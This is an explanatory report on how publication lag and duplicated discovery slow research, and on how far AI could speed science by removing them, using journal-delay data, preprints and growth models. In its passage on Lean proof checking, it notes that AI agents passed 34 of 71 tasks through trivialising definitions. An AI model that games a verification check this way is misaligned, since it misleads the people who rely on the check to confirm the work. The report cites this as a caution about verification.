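# How much faster research would go if AI removed publication lag and duplicated discovery

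## How findings travel between researchers, and what "faster" means

Research teams learn of each other's results mainly through published papers. Writing, reviewing and publishing a paper takes time, so a finding can exist for months or years before the people who could use it hear of it. Meanwhile, another team may be working towards the same finding. Sociologists and economists have studied this delay and duplication since at least the 1950s. AI systems that can draft a paper in minutes and search a whole literature have raised the newer question of how much faster research would go if AI removed the delay and the duplication.

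### One result, from idea to reuse

In February 2012 a team at Leiden University collected X-ray data to find the exact three-dimensional shape of two proteins locked together, an enzyme called cytochrome P450cam and its partner. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) traces the project through dates in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The archive has no dates for the idea and the planning, which came before the data collection. The team took fourteen months to turn the raw data into a finished structure, which it deposited in the archive on April 3, 2013. Nearly all journals require this deposit before they will publish.

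The researchers then write up the work, if they have not already started. Journals' own figures for delay usually start at the day of submission. The Scientist's *Research remand* tells how Ryan O'Donnell, a doctoral student at Utah State University, came to suspect in 2007 that such figures missed much of the delay, because a finished project can wait a long time before anyone submits it. Some projects are never submitted. In *Scientific Utopia*, Nosek and Bar-Anan (2012) describe colleagues in one field who had all tried the same obvious approach, failed, and not written it up, and who learned of each other's attempts only by chance.

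After submission, an editor, usually a working scientist, reads the paper and either rejects it or sends it to between one and five experts in the field for *peer review*. The reviewers judge whether the work is sound and interesting enough to print. They are normally unpaid and anonymous, and they sometimes miss the deadline. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. A revised version may go back to the same reviewers or to new ones, and this repeats until the editor makes a final decision or the authors give up. Authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. Of 62 papers that the psychologist Brian Nosek had submitted uninvited since 1999, only 23 were accepted by the first journal they were sent to. An accepted paper may still wait to be published. PLOS's *Publication process* lists a "preliminary acceptance" before typesetting begins, and a printed journal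 may then hold the paper for a later issue.

The Leiden structure became public on August 21, 2013, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Readers then have to learn that the paper exists, obtain it, read it and decide whether to trust it. *Modeling scholarly communication* (Björk, 2005) maps the whole chain from first research to everyday use in 26 diagrams and 80 separate activities, and gives readers' efforts to find and obtain papers a main place in it. The last step for researchers is to build on the result. Other papers cited the Leiden paper 39 times in its first five years, which is a rough sign of reuse, since authors also cite work they do not depend on.

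A team at the University of California, Irvine, was studying the same pair of proteins as Leiden. It collected data in September 2012, seven months after Leiden, but deposited its structure on March 27, 2013, one week before Leiden did. The archive keeps every deposit secret until publication. Other scientists cannot see that it exists, and even the journal's editor and reviewers get only a receipt. The Leiden team learned of Irvine's structure when it came out in *Science* on June 19, while their own paper was under review.

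So the two teams didn't know about each other's work during planning, experiment, analysis, writing, submission and review, which covers every stage at which one of them could still have changed course without losing much work. Publication only partly solves this problem, because the people who need a paper may still not read it.

### Lag, duplication and overhead

*Publication lag* is the time from a finished result to its formal publication. For Nosek's papers it averaged nearly two years, counting only from first submission. Nosek and Bar-Anan use the term more narrowly, for the wait between acceptance and print. They call the wait for a decision "review lag" and the time authors take to become exhausted by the process "patience lag". The definition here covers all three, plus the time spent writing up the result.

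*Effective lag* is the time between when a result is finished and when another team that could build on it learns of it, through any channel. For news of a closed road, the effective lag might be a few hours for a driver whose neighbour mentions it, and a month for one who finds out only on reaching the barrier.

Researchers most often make effective lag shorter than publication lag by sharing a *preprint*, a paper made public before peer review. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in biology, notes that authors can share their work this way months ahead of the journal and still publish in the journal afterwards. Preprints are so well established in mathematics and physics that researchers treat journal publication as a formality, according to Works in Progress' *The speed of science* (2021). Talks, emails and gossip are faster still. On September 1, 2026, the AI company OpenAI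 set a new model to work on the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, a famous list in mathematics, because its researchers had heard rumours that someone had solved two of them. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company announced a solution to one of them a week later, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Two outside mathematicians had unpublished work on closely related questions. One of them suspects that OpenAI followed a direction it had learned of from them, but OpenAI denies looking at their data. A rival team that hears a rumour of a solution has reason to think the problem can be solved, but it has no proof to build on.

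Effective lag can also be far longer than publication lag. At Christmas 2025 two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used an AI model to solve what they thought was an open problem, number 333 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. They announced it as the first of these problems that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human had. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a paper published 48 years earlier, in 1977.

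Problem 333 is also a case of *duplicated discovery*, in which two or more teams reach substantially the same result without using each other's work. This can happen even when each team acts sensibly given what it knows, just as two housemates might each buy milk on the way home.

Scientists worry about duplication mainly because they could lose credit for their work. Credit for a discovery, which they call *priority*, goes mostly to whoever publishes first, and a team that loses the race has been *scooped*. Hill and Stein find that scooped papers in structural biology, the field of the Leiden and Irvine teams, receive 21 percent fewer citations than the papers that beat them. That penalty is far from winner-takes-all, and smaller than the structural biologists they surveyed expected. But fear of being scooped still affects behaviour. Four in five of those surveyed said they rarely or never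 circulate a finding before the journal prints it, and they have particular reason to be cautious because a structure is expensive to obtain and easy to imitate. In some other competitive fields, such as astrophysics, the same motive favours openness, because a preprint can establish priority and keep other groups away, according to *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013). The desire for priority therefore gives researchers a reason to announce a result quickly once they have it, but much less reason to announce that they are looking for it.

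*Communication overhead*, the broadest of these terms, means the waiting, repeated work, writing, reviewing and searching that research involves because knowledge is spread over many people. Five siblings planning a party together make phone calls, wait for replies, write lists for each other and may still end up with two cakes. One sibling planning it alone would avoid all of that, but she would have to do all the work herself.

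*Speed-up* is the rate of progress after a change divided by the rate before it, with people, money and equipment held fixed. If a bakery that made 40 loaves an hour now makes 50 with the same bakers and oven, its speed-up is 50/40, or 1.25. A speed-up of 1 means no change. Cutting a delay does not by itself raise the rate. For example, a daily newspaper that arrives at six in the morning instead of eight still arrives once a day.

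### The question, and two versions of what AI might do

In this report, "faster" means how much more quickly a field's knowledge would grow if every finding reached every team that could use it as soon as it was finished, and no two teams unknowingly did the same work. Everything else stays the same, including the field's researchers, budgets and equipment. Researchers get no better at having ideas, though they may have them sooner because they hear sooner about the results that prompt them. Knowledge here means distinct findings, so a duplicate result counts only for whatever confirmation it brings.

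AI could bring a field towards that state in a weak or a strong version. In the weak version, AI writes up each result as soon as it is finished, and a perfect search delivers it to everyone who could use it. Work in progress stays private. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) resembles this on a small scale. It is a shared preprint server where groups of AI agents upload their finished reports and retrieve each other's. In the strong version, teams also share their plans, partial results and dead ends as they go.

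The weak version would have kept Barreto and Price from making their Christmas announcement, and there is evidence that existing models can do some of this searching. According to Quanta Magazine, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model in January 2026 on 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open, and found old, forgotten solutions to nine of them. The weak version would also end the problem of unwritten failures, as long as "finished" includes approaches that a team has tried and dropped.

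It cannot stop two teams from working on the same problem at the same time, as a case from July 2026 shows. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the same open question at a talk in Berkeley. It concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to encrypt a message so that nobody can split it into two readable copies. Ragavan used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to work on the question. So did Sahai, with Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither team knew of the other. Ananth and Sahai submitted their proof to a preprint server at 10:35 in the morning on July 23, and Ragavan submitted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* quotes Ragavan as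 saying that the idea was then two weeks and a day old.

Suppose that the weak version had been running. Ragavan would have heard of the other proof at 10:35, with some three hours of the fortnight left. Instant write-up would have brought the warning forward by however long Ananth and Sahai spent on drafting and checking, but no warning could have come before their proof existed, and by then Ragavan was probably close to his own. In the strong version both plans would have been visible soon after the talk, and the three could have joined forces or split the problem. (One part of the story does fall within reach of the weak version. The encryption scheme that the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai was essentially one that other researchers had published earlier that year, and Ananth remembered having seen it only just before posting.)

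If one team finishes at time *f*, the weak version can save another team only the work it would have done after *f*. The strong version can save all of the second team's work. In the protein example, *f* is March 27, 2013, when Irvine deposited its structure. Leiden worked until April 3, so the weak version would have spared it one week out of fourteen months, counted from data collection, plus the writing and the review. Under the strong version, Irvine would have seen in September 2012 that Leiden already had its data, and could have spent the next six months on another protein. The structure would then have been available on April 3, when Leiden finished. That is a week later than under the weak version and eleven weeks before the actual release on June 19, but no second team would have confirmed the structure.

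A team that knows of a rival may still decide to race. Crystallographers once had an honour system that discouraged them from taking on a project others were known to have under way, but Hill and Stein note that it broke down as the field grew larger and more competitive. Other attempts at early sharing lasted better. The Bermuda Principles called for the laboratories of the Human Genome Project to upload new genetic sequences every day, long before the genome was complete. But those laboratories, unlike Leiden and Irvine, were parts of one project with an agreed goal.

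Most discussions of AI-driven research are about making researchers more numerous, faster or smarter, which neither version does. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews from March 2024 in which five AI researchers imagined their company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* compares an ordinary AI company with an automated one that has 50 times the workforce, 50 times as much time for sequential work, and only world-class staff. A company with all these advantages could still have two people solving the same problem. Thirty copies of one researcher, left to choose their own projects, might well duplicate work more often than thirty strangers, because they would start with the same hunches.

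In practice, the gains overlap. An AI that drafts papers shortens publication lag and also saves researchers the hours they would have spent writing. Those saved hours reduce communication overhead, but they amount to extra labour, so an estimate of how much lag and duplication slow research has to exclude them or count them separately.

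## How long publication takes and what the time is spent on

Many journals print the dates they received and accepted each paper. Most measurements of publication lag use those dates, so they miss any time the manuscript spent at other journals before reaching the one that published it.

### Delays by field

*The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) found that the average paper appeared 12.2 months after submission, with 6.4 months from submission to acceptance and 5.8 from acceptance to publication. Björk and Solomon randomly selected 135 journals from Scopus, a large index of academic journals, with fifteen from each of nine fields. They recorded the dates of twenty papers from each journal, working backwards from the end of 2012.

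| Field | Submission to acceptance (months) | Acceptance to publication (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Biomedicine | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Earth science | 5.7 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Arts and letters | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |

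A paper's field is a poor predictor of how long it will take to publish. Differences between papers in the same journal account for 56 percent of the variation in time to acceptance, while differences between fields account for only 12 percent. The journal accounts for 71 percent of the variation in time from acceptance to publication, since every paper in a journal waits in the same queue for typesetting and space in an issue.

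The 12.2 months is an average over fields, each counted equally however many papers it publishes. Two publishers, Elsevier and Springer, supplied more than half of the sample, because Björk and Solomon could use only journals that print their dates. They also measured the time until the finished issue came out, although many journals were already posting accepted papers online before then.

Himmelstein's *The history of publishing delays* measures delays up to online publication and covers far more papers, from a narrower area. He used the dates that publishers had deposited in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, up to the end of 2015. Across the 3.3 million articles with usable dates, the median time from submission to acceptance stayed at around 100 days from 1981 onward. The median time from acceptance to online publication roughly halved after the early 2000s and settled at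 about 25 days from 2009.

The total is about four months, compared with nine and a half months for biomedicine in the table. Most of the difference is the wait for the printed issue. Averages are also higher than medians when a few papers take years.

Himmelstein did the analysis for *Nature*, whose reporter had heard from many scientists that delays were getting worse. The median delay had not increased, but Physics Today's *How long does it take to publish a research paper* (2016) reports from the same data that turnaround rose over about a decade from 85 days to 150 at *Nature* and from 37 to 125 at *PLoS ONE*, a very large open-access journal. Longer delays were more common at the journals where authors most wanted to publish, so the scientists who complained may have been right about the journals they were using.

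The newest figures, for cell biology, come from *Hold On Hope*, an April 2026 post on the blog Quantixed that uses PubMed data for 17 journals in 2025. The median time from submission to publication was 57 days at *Cells*, 222 at the *EMBO Journal*, which ranks in the middle, and 381.5 at *Nature Cell Biology*. Nearly all of this time came before acceptance. Accepted papers then came out within 6 to 48 days, depending on the journal. One paper at *Nature Communications* took 3,263 days, almost nine years, from submission to publication.

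Economists wait longest for journals to accept their papers. In the World Bank's *The long slog of publishing in economics*, Berk Özler summarises figures that Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson collected for five leading economics journals. Papers published in 2012 and 2013 had taken just under 25 months on average from submission to acceptance, and the slowest tenth had taken at least 42. In 2020 the average was 26 months, and the slowest tenth took at least 50. The same measure averaged 13 months for political science and psychology journals, and 6 months for *Nature* and *PNAS*.

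Economics and business papers in the table's wider sample waited 10.8 months for acceptance, less than half as long as papers at these elite journals. Review times at five leading economics journals rose from 8.7 months to 20.7 between 1970 and 1999, according to a count by the economist Glenn Ellison that Björk and Solomon cite. The main reason seems to be that papers went through more rounds of revision.

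### Rejections and restarted clocks

None of these figures includes time at journals that turned the paper down. In *A billion-dollar donation* (2021), Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe estimate that of every 100 submissions, journals accept 30, reject 45 without sending them to reviewers (a *desk rejection*) and reject 25 after review. They call these shares speculative, though the acceptance share is close to Brian Nosek's own record of a little over a third accepted at the first journal.

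Authors who move a paper to another journal usually have to reformat it, since journals set their own rules for word counts, fonts and figures. One top medical journal requires decimal points to be raised to the middle of the line. *Publish or perish* (Huber, 2019) describes a Stanford-led survey of 203 biomedical authors, most of whom had spent one to three days or more on reformatting alone. Because they had other deadlines, reformatting delayed most papers by over two weeks, and a fifth of them by up to three months.

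A rough calculation can estimate how much time rejections add. Suppose a paper has a 30 percent chance at every journal and its authors never give up. It will need 3.3 submissions on average, with 1.5 desk rejections and 0.8 rejections after review. If a desk rejection takes two weeks, a rejection after review takes three months, and each move to a new journal takes another two weeks, the rejections add a little over four months, raising the average from 12.2 months to more than 16. The durations for the two kinds of rejection are guesses, and authors often try a less selective journal after each rejection, which improves their chances. But the estimate is still low compared with Nosek's papers, which took nearly two years from first submission.

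Journals can also make themselves look faster than they are. Some editors reject a paper and invite the authors to resubmit it when they could have asked for a revision. The resubmission then counts as a new paper, and the time to acceptance is measured from the later date. Himmelstein concludes that the dates in PubMed probably understate how long it takes to get a paper accepted.

Almost all journals forbid authors to submit a paper to more than one journal at a time, so authors must wait for one journal's decision before trying another. Journals justify the rule by saying it saves reviewers' time. Law journals at leading American universities allow simultaneous submission, and several legal scholars have written that delays there are much shorter than in other fields, though Björk and Solomon could find no study that had measured them.

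### Hours of reading, months of waiting

Reviewing takes up only about 1 percent of the working hours between submission and acceptance. Aczel and his co-authors cautiously estimate, from surveys of reviewers, that a review takes six hours. They assume that an accepted paper gets two reviews in its first round and one in its second. The first two reviewers can work at the same time, so the reviewing takes about 12 hours from start to finish. Submission to acceptance takes 6.4 months on average, or about 1,100 working hours.

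The rest of the time, the paper is waiting for an editor or reviewer to get to it, or its authors are revising it. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that just finding willing reviewers now takes months.

Three of the five most prestigious economics journals gave Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson detailed records, which let them separate the time papers spent with authors from the time they spent at the journal. About half of the papers went through three rounds of submission, and almost a quarter went through four. A typical paper spent about a year with the editors and reviewers and another year with its authors. The slowest tenth spent more than two years with their authors and nearly two at the journal.

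Authors spend some of their time on real work. A referee wrote a ten-page report on one of Özler's papers, and the replies brought the document to more than thirty pages. Özler also knows economists who keep money in reserve in case an editor asks for more data. Papers that went through more rounds of revision went on to receive about 20 to 25 percent more citations, though this may be because promising papers get more invitations to revise. Among papers with the same number of rounds, those that spent longer with their authors received fewer citations. The three economists suspect procrastination. Özler thinks it more than plausible that the extra effort improves papers, and doubts that this kind of data can settle the matter.

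Production takes up the time between acceptance and publication. In Björk and Solomon's sample, this stage took 1.8 months at seven journals that had been open-access from the start, compared with the average of 5.8 months. These journals publish each paper as soon as it is ready instead of waiting to fill an issue. Seven journals are too few to prove much, but the PubMed figure of 25 days also suggests that production can take much less than 5.8 months.

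The average paper in 2012 took about a year to publish. It spent about five months waiting for a printed issue and somewhat under a month in typesetting and proofs. If other fields resemble economics, the authors had the paper for about three of the remaining months, and the editors and reviewers had it for another three. Online publication has since eliminated most of the wait for an issue.

Peer review also takes labour, which belongs to communication overhead and would exist even if every step were instant. Aczel and colleagues start from 4.7 million articles published in 2020 and add an estimated 3.8 million submissions that journals reviewed and rejected. They estimate that these required 21.8 million reviews and 131 million hours. That is a year of full-time work for about 74,000 people, at the 1,767 hours that an American works in a year. Their own figure of almost 15,000 years counts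 24 hours to a day. More than a third of the hours went on papers that the journal then rejected, and reviewers at other journals often had to read those papers again.

The total is large because there are many reviewers. The average reviewer writes 4.73 reviews a year, which takes 28 hours, or less than 2 percent of a working year. Reformatting is a smaller burden still. The Stanford team estimates that it costs over $1 billion a year worldwide, or somewhat more than $430 for each of 2.3 million papers. If AI did all the reviewing and formatting, each researcher would gain a few working days a year, but their papers could come out months earlier.

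### What preprints have already removed

If authors post a preprint on the day they submit, readers avoid the journal's entire delay and the delay from any rejections. On the 2012 figures, that saves about nine months in chemistry and almost eighteen in business and economics. At the cell biology journals in 2025, it would save between two months and a year. Posting only after acceptance saves just the production time.

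Researchers in some fields already get most of this saving, while those in others get very little. Physicists have long posted manuscripts online before submitting them to journals, as have economists, who call them working papers. Economics has the slowest journals in the table, but an economist may read a colleague's result two years before a journal accepts it. Structural biology has faster journals, but most of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey don't share a finding until it is published. They could easily wait longer than economists to learn of a rival's result, so a ranking of fields by publication lag can differ greatly from a ranking by effective lag.

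Authors have several reasons not to post preprints. Some journals do not accept work that has already appeared in public, and some medical journals forbid authors to discuss a result with the press before publication. A preprint also does less for a career than a journal article. *Hold On Hope* points out that universities still judge researchers mainly by journal publications. Many of those researchers are on short contracts, so they have good reason to complain about slow journals even in a field where everyone has already read the preprint.

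Preprints also don't shorten the time authors wait before posting. Özler describes economists who could publish the two-year results of an experiment but wait for the five-year results. Many also present a draft at one seminar after another before submitting it, so that likely editors and referees will have seen it. Other researchers at least learn about the work at these seminars.

Citations might show whether researchers use a result sooner when they can read it sooner, but they are easy to misread. Björk and Solomon mention a study of neuroscience journals by Tort and colleagues (2011), which found that a longer gap between online and print publication improved a journal's impact factor. The impact factor counts citations in a fixed period after the official publication date, so a longer gap gives researchers more time to read a paper before the counting begins. A preprint gives them extra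 time too, so it can look more influential than a paper that readers find equally useful.

Authors also choose which papers to post before publication. If they post their best work, it will collect more citations even if nobody reads it early, so comparing posted and unposted papers cannot isolate the effect of speed. Changes in patent law allow a better test because the law itself changed the date of disclosure. Researchers can also look only at work that built on a result before any journal published it, since that work must have used an early version.

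Mathematics in 2026 had clear cases of this. In August the AI company Anthropic announced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. By September another mathematician had posted a different proof of the same bounds. Two groups posted papers about the construction used in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result within a month of its announcement. At the average speed of a mathematics journal, the original results would have appeared more than a year after they were announced.

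Researchers who study AI depend on the same fast channels. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues released *AI in Science*, a survey of scientists, in September 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira consulted it on September 22 and used it in their argument in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, dated the same month, so the effective lag was a matter of days. Much of the other recent work they cite is preprints, company reports and public leaderboards.

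The field could hardly work any other way. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite measurements of the longest software or research tasks that AI agents can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For recent models, that length has doubled about every four months. At that rate, if a test of an agent took a year to reach print, new agents could by then handle tasks about eight times as long.

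Once publication is this fast, the remaining delay comes from people's limited attention. Gusev and Bernal Neira got some of their results from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had been on sale to the public for almost two months before they tried it on their problem. Companies also add delay when they hold results back. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model had resolved more than 100 further open problems, whose solutions it had not yet published.

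### Which part AI can remove

Email did not consistently speed up journals, though it once seemed likely to. Kling and Swygart-Hobaugh, cited by Björk and Solomon, compared journals in the 1970s or around 1980 with the same journals in 2000. The delay in chemistry and physics fell only from 6.5 months to 5.8, and in economics, management and psychology it rose from 9.0 months to 23.8. Manuscripts travelled faster, but editors and authors took longer over them. AI could have a similar effect, because reviewers may ask for more revisions if each one takes less time.

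Editors can also remove a lot of delay without AI. At *AER: Insights*, an economics journal from the publisher of the *American Economic Review*, accepted papers take an average of four months from submission to acceptance, and nine in ten take five months or less. At other economics journals, which draw authors and reviewers from the same profession, the process takes two years.

Formatting is the easiest thing to hand over to AI, which scientists already use for a lot of their paperwork. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. An AI that reformats a paper for a new journal within minutes would save the days of work, as well as the two weeks or more that authors lose by putting the job off.

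Editors could also stop searching for reviewers if they accepted AI ones, which are always available. Blekhman argues that AI currently improves almost none of the physical, institutional and human processes that set the pace of research. That is fair under the rules most journals follow, but it underrates what AI could do if journals changed those rules, because so much of the publication time is spent waiting.

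It is harder to say whether AI reviews well enough, but the human standard is modest. In controlled trials, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in a manuscript. AI reviewers have different weaknesses. In one test that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, nine AI judges shared so many mistakes that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. In another, automated checkers caught nearly all the failures planted in a program when they had its logs, but were worse at noticing when a paper and its code disagreed. The two researchers stress that such results apply to the models tested, and that newer ones may do better.

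People or AI systems still have to check research, and there is more and more to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a research topic and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of theory. The two researchers have found no major scientific error in what they have checked so far, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

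Much of the checking is spent on results that turn out to be useless. In Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, the model flagged 212 candidate answers. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful. That is about fifteen graded answers for each meaningful one, and most of the meaningful answers were rediscoveries.

Codreanu and his co-authors found the same shift among 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, and they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. A typical scientist could spend a quarter of the saved time on checking and still save about five hours a week. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells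 AI models, led the survey.

In some kinds of work, checking takes up most of the time that AI frees. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) interviewed people who have to judge whether results from animals will hold in patients. One said that AI made it much faster to write a search query, but that reading the papers was still the slow part. Others had come across invented papers, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries from AI, so they spent more of their effort checking.

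Mathematicians are furthest along in automating the check. They can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer tests every step. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Someone must still confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about, because a badly chosen definition can make a theorem trivial. In one group of AI agents, 34 of 71 tasks passed the checker through such a shortcut. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so confirming it is a small part of the work.

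Understanding the proof takes longer. Mathematicians were still going through OpenAI's 166-page report weeks after the computer had finished. Thang Luong, who leads a mathematics project at Google DeepMind, expects AI to produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them, which he calls "proof indigestion".

A computer cannot check a claim about cells or patients in this way. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Before the team had published its answer, Penadés put the problem to an AI agent, which within two days ranked the team's hypothesis first of five. That could have saved years of searching, but Penadés would still have needed the team's experiments to tell which hypothesis was right. Robots can do some laboratory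 work faster, though cells still need time to grow. When a reviewer asks for a new experiment, the revision takes at least as long as the experiment, even with AI.

Human reviewers will also have more papers to review. Early measurements link detected use of generative AI to between 36 and 60 percent more preprints. If all authors sent that many more papers to journals, and reviewers worked as they do now, the 131 million hours of reviewing would grow to between 178 and 209 million. The number of reviewers would not grow to match, so papers would wait longer for a reviewer.

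A field could drop formal review and leave the checking to readers, as already happens when someone relies on a preprint. Results would arrive sooner, but the field might spend more total time on checking. Three reviews of a paper take 18 hours, while twenty teams that each spent six hours checking it before building on it would spend 120 hours. An AI check would save that time only if all twenty teams were willing to accept it.

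## When a delay slows progress and when it does not

A journal that takes a year to publish each paper still publishes as many papers each month as it would without the delay, so science does not lose a year per discovery. The authors already know their results and have usually started their next project. Most other teams are working on questions that don't depend on the paper. The delay can hold up only the teams whose next step needs the result, and most of those have other work to do in the meantime.

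Sometimes, though, many people need a result right away. One paper from the COVID-19 pandemic took 197 days from submission to acceptance, according to Gladstone Institutes, a biomedical research organisation. The researchers had posted it on the preprint server bioRxiv, and one of them said waiting for the journal would have meant "withholding information that was needed for the wider conversation".

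### Steps that wait for other steps

In project planning, the *critical path* is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. It determines when the project finishes. If a stew takes two hours and the rice takes twenty minutes, a faster rice cooker will not get dinner ready any sooner.

Suppose a drug trial needs results from two other teams. The first result takes 24 months of work and another 12 to reach the trial team. The second takes 30 months of work and reaches the trial team immediately. The trial can start in month 36. If the first result also arrived immediately, the trial could start in month 30, when the second result is ready, so removing the 12-month delay would save six months. If the second result took 40 months, removing the delay would save nothing.

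A simple formula gives the gain for a single chain. Each step takes *W* months of work. In a share *s* of the steps, the team must first wait *L* months to learn of another team's result. The remaining steps start at once, for instance because a team is building on its own work. The average step then takes *W* + *sL* months with the wait and *W* months without it, so removing the wait gives:

speed-up = (*W* + *sL*) / *W*

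| Work per step, *W* (months) | Lag, *L* (months) | Share of steps that wait, *s* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.03 |

These calculations are illustrative, and the 0.25 is a guess. Twelve months was about the average journal delay in 2012, but *L* is the effective lag, which is near zero for a team that reads a preprint on the day it appears.

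The formula also assumes that a team can do nothing towards a step until the other team's result arrives. If the team can spend two of the three months in the last row preparing samples or writing code, only one month of waiting is left, and the speed-up falls to 1.01. Removing the waits would double the speed of a chain only if the average wait were as long as the work, which means two years if each step takes two years of work.

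A given lag matters more when the work is quick. If a step takes 6 months instead of 24, the gain in the last row rises from 3 percent to 12.5 percent, so the same lag would delay research proportionally more if AI sped up the work without shortening the lag. In a pandemic, a team might need six months for a step that depends entirely on a result it has not seen. A wait of 197 days would then more than double the time the step takes.

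A field has many projects under way, and its researchers can switch between them. Suppose a team has two projects and works on one whenever the other is waiting. The team is never idle, so removing the waits can't increase the number of steps it completes in a year. Without the waits, it could finish the first project sooner by postponing the second, which is worth a lot if the first leads to a vaccine and the second doesn't.

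When a field's researchers are busy, a delay slows the field as a whole only if it makes their work less productive. That can happen when they use an old method because they have not heard of a better one, or choose a project that a recent result has made pointless.

### Research that builds on earlier research

Economists often assume that researchers produce more when they have more knowledge to build on. In the simplest version, the knowledge they add each year is a fixed fraction *δ* of the knowledge available to them. If findings take *τ* years to reach other researchers, the knowledge available today is what existed *τ* years ago.

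Suppose knowledge grows steadily at a rate *g*. The stock *τ* years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−*gτ*), where e is about 2.718. New knowledge as a fraction of today's stock is therefore:

*g* = *δ*e^(−*gτ*)

Without the lag, the growth rate would be *δ*, which is e^(*gτ*) times *g*. At 5 percent growth and a one-year lag, the speed-up is e^0.05, or about 1.05, so growth would rise from 5 percent a year to about 5.3 percent. This is because researchers a year out of date have about 5 percent less to build on and produce about 5 percent less.

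A one-year lag slows a field more when its knowledge grows faster, because more of what is currently known is still unpublished. At 20 percent growth a year, removing the lag makes research 1.22 times as fast. In a field whose knowledge doubles every year, removing it makes research twice as fast, because half of everything known is less than a year old.

A similar equation appears in earlier research on how science grows. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a model in which the number of scientists is constant and a field's growth depends on its important publications from some time earlier. The delay in that model is the time it takes to build up a fundamental result, but a publication lag would enter the equation in the same way.

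The formula probably overstates the loss, because it applies the delay to all knowledge, including a team's own results and what the team hears from colleagues. If only a quarter of the useful knowledge arrives a year late and the rest arrives immediately, removing the lag raises a 5 percent growth rate by about 1.2 percent of its value. The formula also leaves out everything else that limits research, such as the time an experiment takes.

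Much larger estimates circulate among biologists. WIRED's *Biology's Roiling Debate Over Publishing Research Early* credits the Stanford bioengineer Stephen Quake with estimating that progress would become five times as fast within a decade if each preprint inspired the work of two other people. An interviewer for STEMCELL Technologies, a biotechnology company, later repeated the figure to bioRxiv's co-founder Richard Sever. Sever, Roeder and colleagues (2019), in *bioRxiv*, cite a talk by Quake in explaining the hope that faster sharing would "increase the pace of research itself".

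If each piece of work inspires two more and each generation takes about 2.6 years, including a year of publication lag, the amount of new work doubles 3.8 times in a decade. Without the lag, a generation takes about 1.6 years and the amount doubles 6.1 times. The extra 2.3 doublings make the amount of new work at the end of the decade about five times as large.

That gap builds up over ten years of compounding, with each generation arriving only 1.6 times as fast. It also depends on the number of researchers, or the work each of them does, doubling with every generation. A small new field can grow like that for a few years by attracting people from other fields, but biology as a whole can't. At 5 percent growth, removing a one-year lag would leave a field with about 2.6 percent more knowledge after ten years.

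Caballero and Jaffe (1993) also estimated the effect from data in *How High are the Giants' Shoulders*. They built a model of economic growth in which inventors take time to learn of each other's ideas, and estimated that time from patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. They sampled one in every hundred patents granted in the United States from 1975 to 1992, or 12,592 patents with more than 80,000 citations.

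In Caballero and Jaffe's model, the chance that an inventor knows of an idea depends on the idea's age. Their estimates imply that half of inventors know of an idea after one year and three-quarters after two, with an average lag of about 1.4 years. Ideas also become obsolete as newer ones replace them. Caballero and Jaffe concluded that knowledge spreads so fast that the model behaves "essentially as if diffusion were instantaneous".

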